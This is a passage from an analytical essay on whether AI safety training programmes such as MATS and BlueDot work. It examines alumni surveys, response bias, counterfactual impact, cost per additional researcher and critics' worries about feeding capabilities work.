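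The older surveys give more detail about who answered. In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 replied, a response rate of 46%. Of those, 49% had a job or internship in alignment or AI control (keeping AI systems in check even if they are misaligned), and 29% were doing alignment research independently. One person (1.4%) worked on making AI systems more powerful.

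The first two groups add up to 78%, but more than half of the alumni didn't reply. The true share was about 36% if none of the non-respondents worked on alignment, and about 90% if all of them did. "Independent research" can also mean different things. One respondent had been applying for AI safety jobs for years and found living on short-term grants too stressful.

A review of the MATS extension that ran from April to July 2024 found weaker results. About five months after it ended, 18 of the 36 participants answered questions. Eleven were working full-time on AI safety, four were doing some safety-related work, and three had no job or funding. Most participants had wanted to join a frontier lab (a company building the most advanced AI), but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to and did. With 18 replies, one person shifts a percentage by more than five points. Still, MATS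 had picked these people from 50 applicants for extra support. It attributed their difficulties partly to a shortage of safety jobs, which is some evidence against the view that the field's main problem is a shortage of people.

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies, mostly from recent cohorts. The published analysis has no named author, but its writer had MATS's application data and was helping to plan the autumn 2026 intake, so it is best treated as MATS's own work. Of the 106 respondents the analysis sorts by cohort, about 64% had published something since the programme. For the two most recent groups, the share was 40% or less, probably because they had less time to publish.

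The employment figures in that analysis are too inconsistent to use. For the latest group, the table puts 94% at AI safety organisations and 100% at frontier labs, which can't both describe current employers unless nearly everyone is counted in both categories. The text below the table gives 50–80% or more for safety organisations, but the lowest figure in the table is 83%. The text also ranks connections and a stronger CV above skills as benefits of MATS, but skills got the most votes (32, against 30 for the CV and 24 for connections). The analysis warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply, and treats its results as an upper bound.

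Christopher Clay avoided the problem of non-response by reading LinkedIn profiles. His *Where do AI Safety Fellows go* covers 647 people from nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS but none from ARENA or BlueDot. He estimated that around 80% worked in AI safety, which agrees with MATS's figure, but he had no formal definition of AI safety work and admitted to "eyeballing it a bit". People who have left the field may also be less likely to list a fellowship on their profile.

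His data on overlap are more reliable. About a fifth of the 647 had done at least one other fellowship, and seven people had moved directly between MATS and ARENA. Each programme can count such a person as a success, so adding up the programmes' results would count some careers twice.

### Would they have got there anyway?

None of these studies has a comparison group. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, Laura Thomas-Walters (2026) looked for comparison groups at 17 programmes, including MATS, ARENA and BlueDot, and found that none had published one. None had followed up the applicants it rejected, and programmes that discussed their counterfactual impact had only asked participants about it.

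In MATS's 2024 survey, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Such answers can settle little, because "possibly" is a weak claim and MATS did not report how many people chose it. Only 24% said that MATS had brought their publication forward by a month or more.

Thirty percent of the alumni also said they would have done MATS without a stipend. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, thought this answer might matter most. She argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered the field anyway, so MATS may be measuring how well it selects people, not how much it helps them. But the answer could also count in MATS's favor, because someone willing to work there unpaid presumably expected to get something they couldn't get elsewhere.

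She also points out that a placement adds to the field only if the employer would not otherwise have found someone equally good. Nobody has published evidence on this for any of the 17 programmes. She cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, in a field that is mainly short of senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers. If that is right, many junior researchers are competing for the same jobs, and training one more may only change who gets hired.

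Kidd replies that MATS aims to help people enter the field sooner more than to recruit people who would never have entered it. Without MATS, he argues, junior researchers would move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answered their emails. This is plausible, but it weakens the multiplier argument, in which the gain was a whole career, because someone who enters the field a year early adds only a year of work. That year could still be a large share of the time that matters if very powerful AI is close, as Kidd believes.

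Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected, 18 months after the decision. Programmes already hold the application scores, and much of the career information is public, so they would not have to change how they run their cohorts. But most cohorts are too small to study alone, so programmes would have to pool their data. The comparison would measure the effect on borderline applicants and could miss the effect on the strongest ones. In the discussion below her audit, Kidd wrote that Coefficient Giving had carried out several detailed internal investigations of MATS's impact, none of them public.

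A few exceptional cases could matter more than the average result. MATS's supporters most often cite Apollo Research, whose founder, Marius Hobbhahn, says in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that it "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". MATS gave him time to develop a research agenda and run experiments, and he met some of Apollo's first staff there. He also credits a personal grant, the donors who provided Apollo's starting capital, and people in the Bay Area who encouraged him, including his MATS mentor, Evan Hubinger. If Apollo needed all of these, any one of them could be given full credit for its existence.

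Hobbhahn is well placed to judge whether he would have founded Apollo, but less so to judge whether someone else would have started similar work. Jesse Hoogland, who runs the research organisation Timaeus, was more cautious about his own group. He thought something like its research agenda would probably have come about anyway, but more than a year later.

### What BlueDot's 2022 course cost

The best evidence for BlueDot is its own follow-up of an alignment course it ran in 2022. BlueDot offered places to 342 of 450 applicants, at a cost of £440 per student. Judging by their applications, 18 of the 342 (5%) were already working on AI safety. BlueDot later searched for each person online and sent a survey in January 2024. It concluded that 123 of them, which it gives as 37%, were by then working on AI safety roughly full-time.

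The course cost about £150,000 in total (342 × £440), and 105 more people were working on AI safety afterwards (109 if calculated from the rounded percentages). If the course caused the whole increase, it cost about £1,400 per additional person.

BlueDot's course almost certainly didn't bring all 105 people into AI safety. They had applied for a course on AI alignment, and 85 of them had already said they wanted to work in the field. BlueDot claims only to have helped those 85 find good roles sooner and do better in them. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career, and BlueDot believes most of them would not be in AI safety without the course. The cost per person is about £7,500 if all 20 are counted, and nearly £14,000 if only 11 are, the smallest number that is still "most". These figures give the course no credit for helping the 85, so they may understate its value.

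BlueDot based even the claim about the 20 on its own reading of their old career plans and survey answers. The field was growing over those two years, and some of them might have entered it by another route. BlueDot also had no reliable attendance records in 2022, so some of the 123 may have barely taken part. It published nothing about the 108 applicants it turned away, who would have been an obvious comparison group.

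The estimate doesn't apply to the 2025 grant either, because at past enrolment that grant comes to about $6,800 per student, more than ten times the 2022 cost. BlueDot more recently claimed that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles within six months", but Thomas-Walters found no definition of an impactful role, no number of graduates and no method behind the claim.

### What a place at MATS costs

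The two-year grant provides about $11.8 million a year, or roughly $59,000 per fellow if MATS runs two cohorts of about 100 people each year. Kidd puts the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. The stipend and computing budget for summer 2026 come to $27,000, which would leave about $14,000 of Kidd's figure for everything else a fellow receives. The remaining $18,000 or so of the grant per fellow presumably pays for extensions and for costs that don't rise with each new fellow, such as permanent staff.

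The estimate of $59,000 per person could be too high or too low. If the move to three cohorts a year means that the grant covers five cohorts of 110 people, the cost falls to about $43,000 per person. But the estimate leaves out other donors' money, donated computing credits and the time of volunteer mentors. It also leaves out the untraced $5.9 million that MATS received in 2025, which would add almost $30,000 per person if it was for the same 200 fellows.

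The $59,000 figure is the cost per fellow, not per additional safety researcher. If half the fellows entered the field only because of MATS, each additional researcher cost about $118,000. If only one in ten did, the cost was $590,000. The published evidence doesn't rule out either figure.

### The funder's survey

Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team also surveyed people in 2020 and 2023 who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and asked what had shaped their careers. In the 2023 survey, 60% of the 329 respondents named something the team funded among their top four influences. Bergal reports in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that respondents most often named university groups (25%), the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (20%) and effective altruism conferences (12%). Her list also includes SERI MATS, named by six people (2%), and the online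 AI Safety Fundamentals course, named by five (2%), but not ARENA.

So the 60% is evidence for capacity building in general, but hardly any evidence about these three programmes. The 2% figures aren't evidence against the programmes, because the answers mostly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS had trained only a few dozen people and ARENA had not begun. Six mentions may be a lot from so few alumni. Cohorts have since grown far larger, and Bergal thinks newcomers now more often discover AI safety directly, rather than through effective altruism.

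The sample was also biased. The team found respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations that do capacity building, which know the people they have influenced. Respondents also knew who was running the survey, which may have brought the funder's grantees to mind. Bergal acknowledges both problems and says her team tries to correct for them. The survey also left out most of the people who took a course or fellowship and then went into something else, and a correction can't do much about that.

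### Could the training do harm, or make no difference?

Some critics doubt that more trained people would be good, even if the programmes did produce them. One worry is that training supplies staff for capabilities work. Kidd (2023), in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, listed this among several criticisms that he considered "real and important". According to a commenter on Bergal's post, his answer was that far fewer people work on safety than on capabilities, so an extra person adds more to safety. In the commenter's invented example, there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS adds 500 to each group, which reduces the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. That is an improvement if the ratio matters most, but it is less reassuring if safety research mainly needs time, because capabilities work would also go faster.

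In the same 2026 discussion, someone from MATS, presumably Kidd, wrote that "our alumni" hold eight safety jobs for every capabilities job. That is excellent by his standard, since he guessed that MATS would break even with only one new safety researcher for every hundred in capabilities. But it is much worse than the 35 to 1 ratio in the 2024 survey, where 49% had safety jobs or internships and 1.4% had capabilities ones. The 1.4% was one person, and MATS knew of two more alumni in capabilities roles who had replied too late to be counted. According to MATS, one of the three was on Anthropic's pretraining team. The 8 to 1 figure is probably the better guide because it draws on career data gathered over time.

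Another commenter argued that efforts to recruit people to work on AI risk had led, loosely speaking, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and had therefore probably done more harm than good. Bergal replied that anyone who blames those efforts for the companies should also credit them with the whole movement concerned about catastrophic risks. She added that AI now attracts so much money and interest from elsewhere that new programmes can do little to speed it up. Her second point matters more for these grants, since all three companies existed before 2022.

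Another worry is that AI will improve faster than newcomers can learn. One commenter guessed that perhaps half the people who took up AI safety in the following year would never catch up with AI systems at research, and expected AI to surpass top human experts in about 2028. Someone asked whether short timelines should favour direct work, and it was evidently Bergal who replied that people often start doing useful work less than a year after getting involved. She thought the problem mainly affected programmes for high-school students.

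That answer is weaker for MATS. Kidd expects it to take 6 to 18 months to learn how much impact a cohort has had. For the cohort finishing in December 2026, that means mid-2027 to mid-2028, close to the commenter's date. Most of the fellows Open Philanthropy funded between 2022 and 2025 have had longer to contribute.

People also disagree about whether the work itself is worth much. One participant in the discussion called most current alignment work useless, like most work in any field, and thought people in AI safety did more good by helping others understand AI and its risks. If so, counts of papers and research jobs are poor measures of what the money achieved. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that some capacity building is predictably very good and some predictably very bad, depending roughly on where people end up. He favoured putting them in positions where their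 main incentive is to help others see accurately what is going on, and opposed funnelling them to places that reward building more powerful AI or gaining personal power.

Bergal accepts that some programmes may do harm, but her best guess is that the overall effect has been very positive. She encourages sceptics to judge each kind of work separately. Habryka didn't say where he would put MATS. Many of its mentors work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and its surveys generally count a job on a safety team at such a company as alignment work. By Habryka's test, some of those jobs might belong on the other side of the 8 to 1 ratio.
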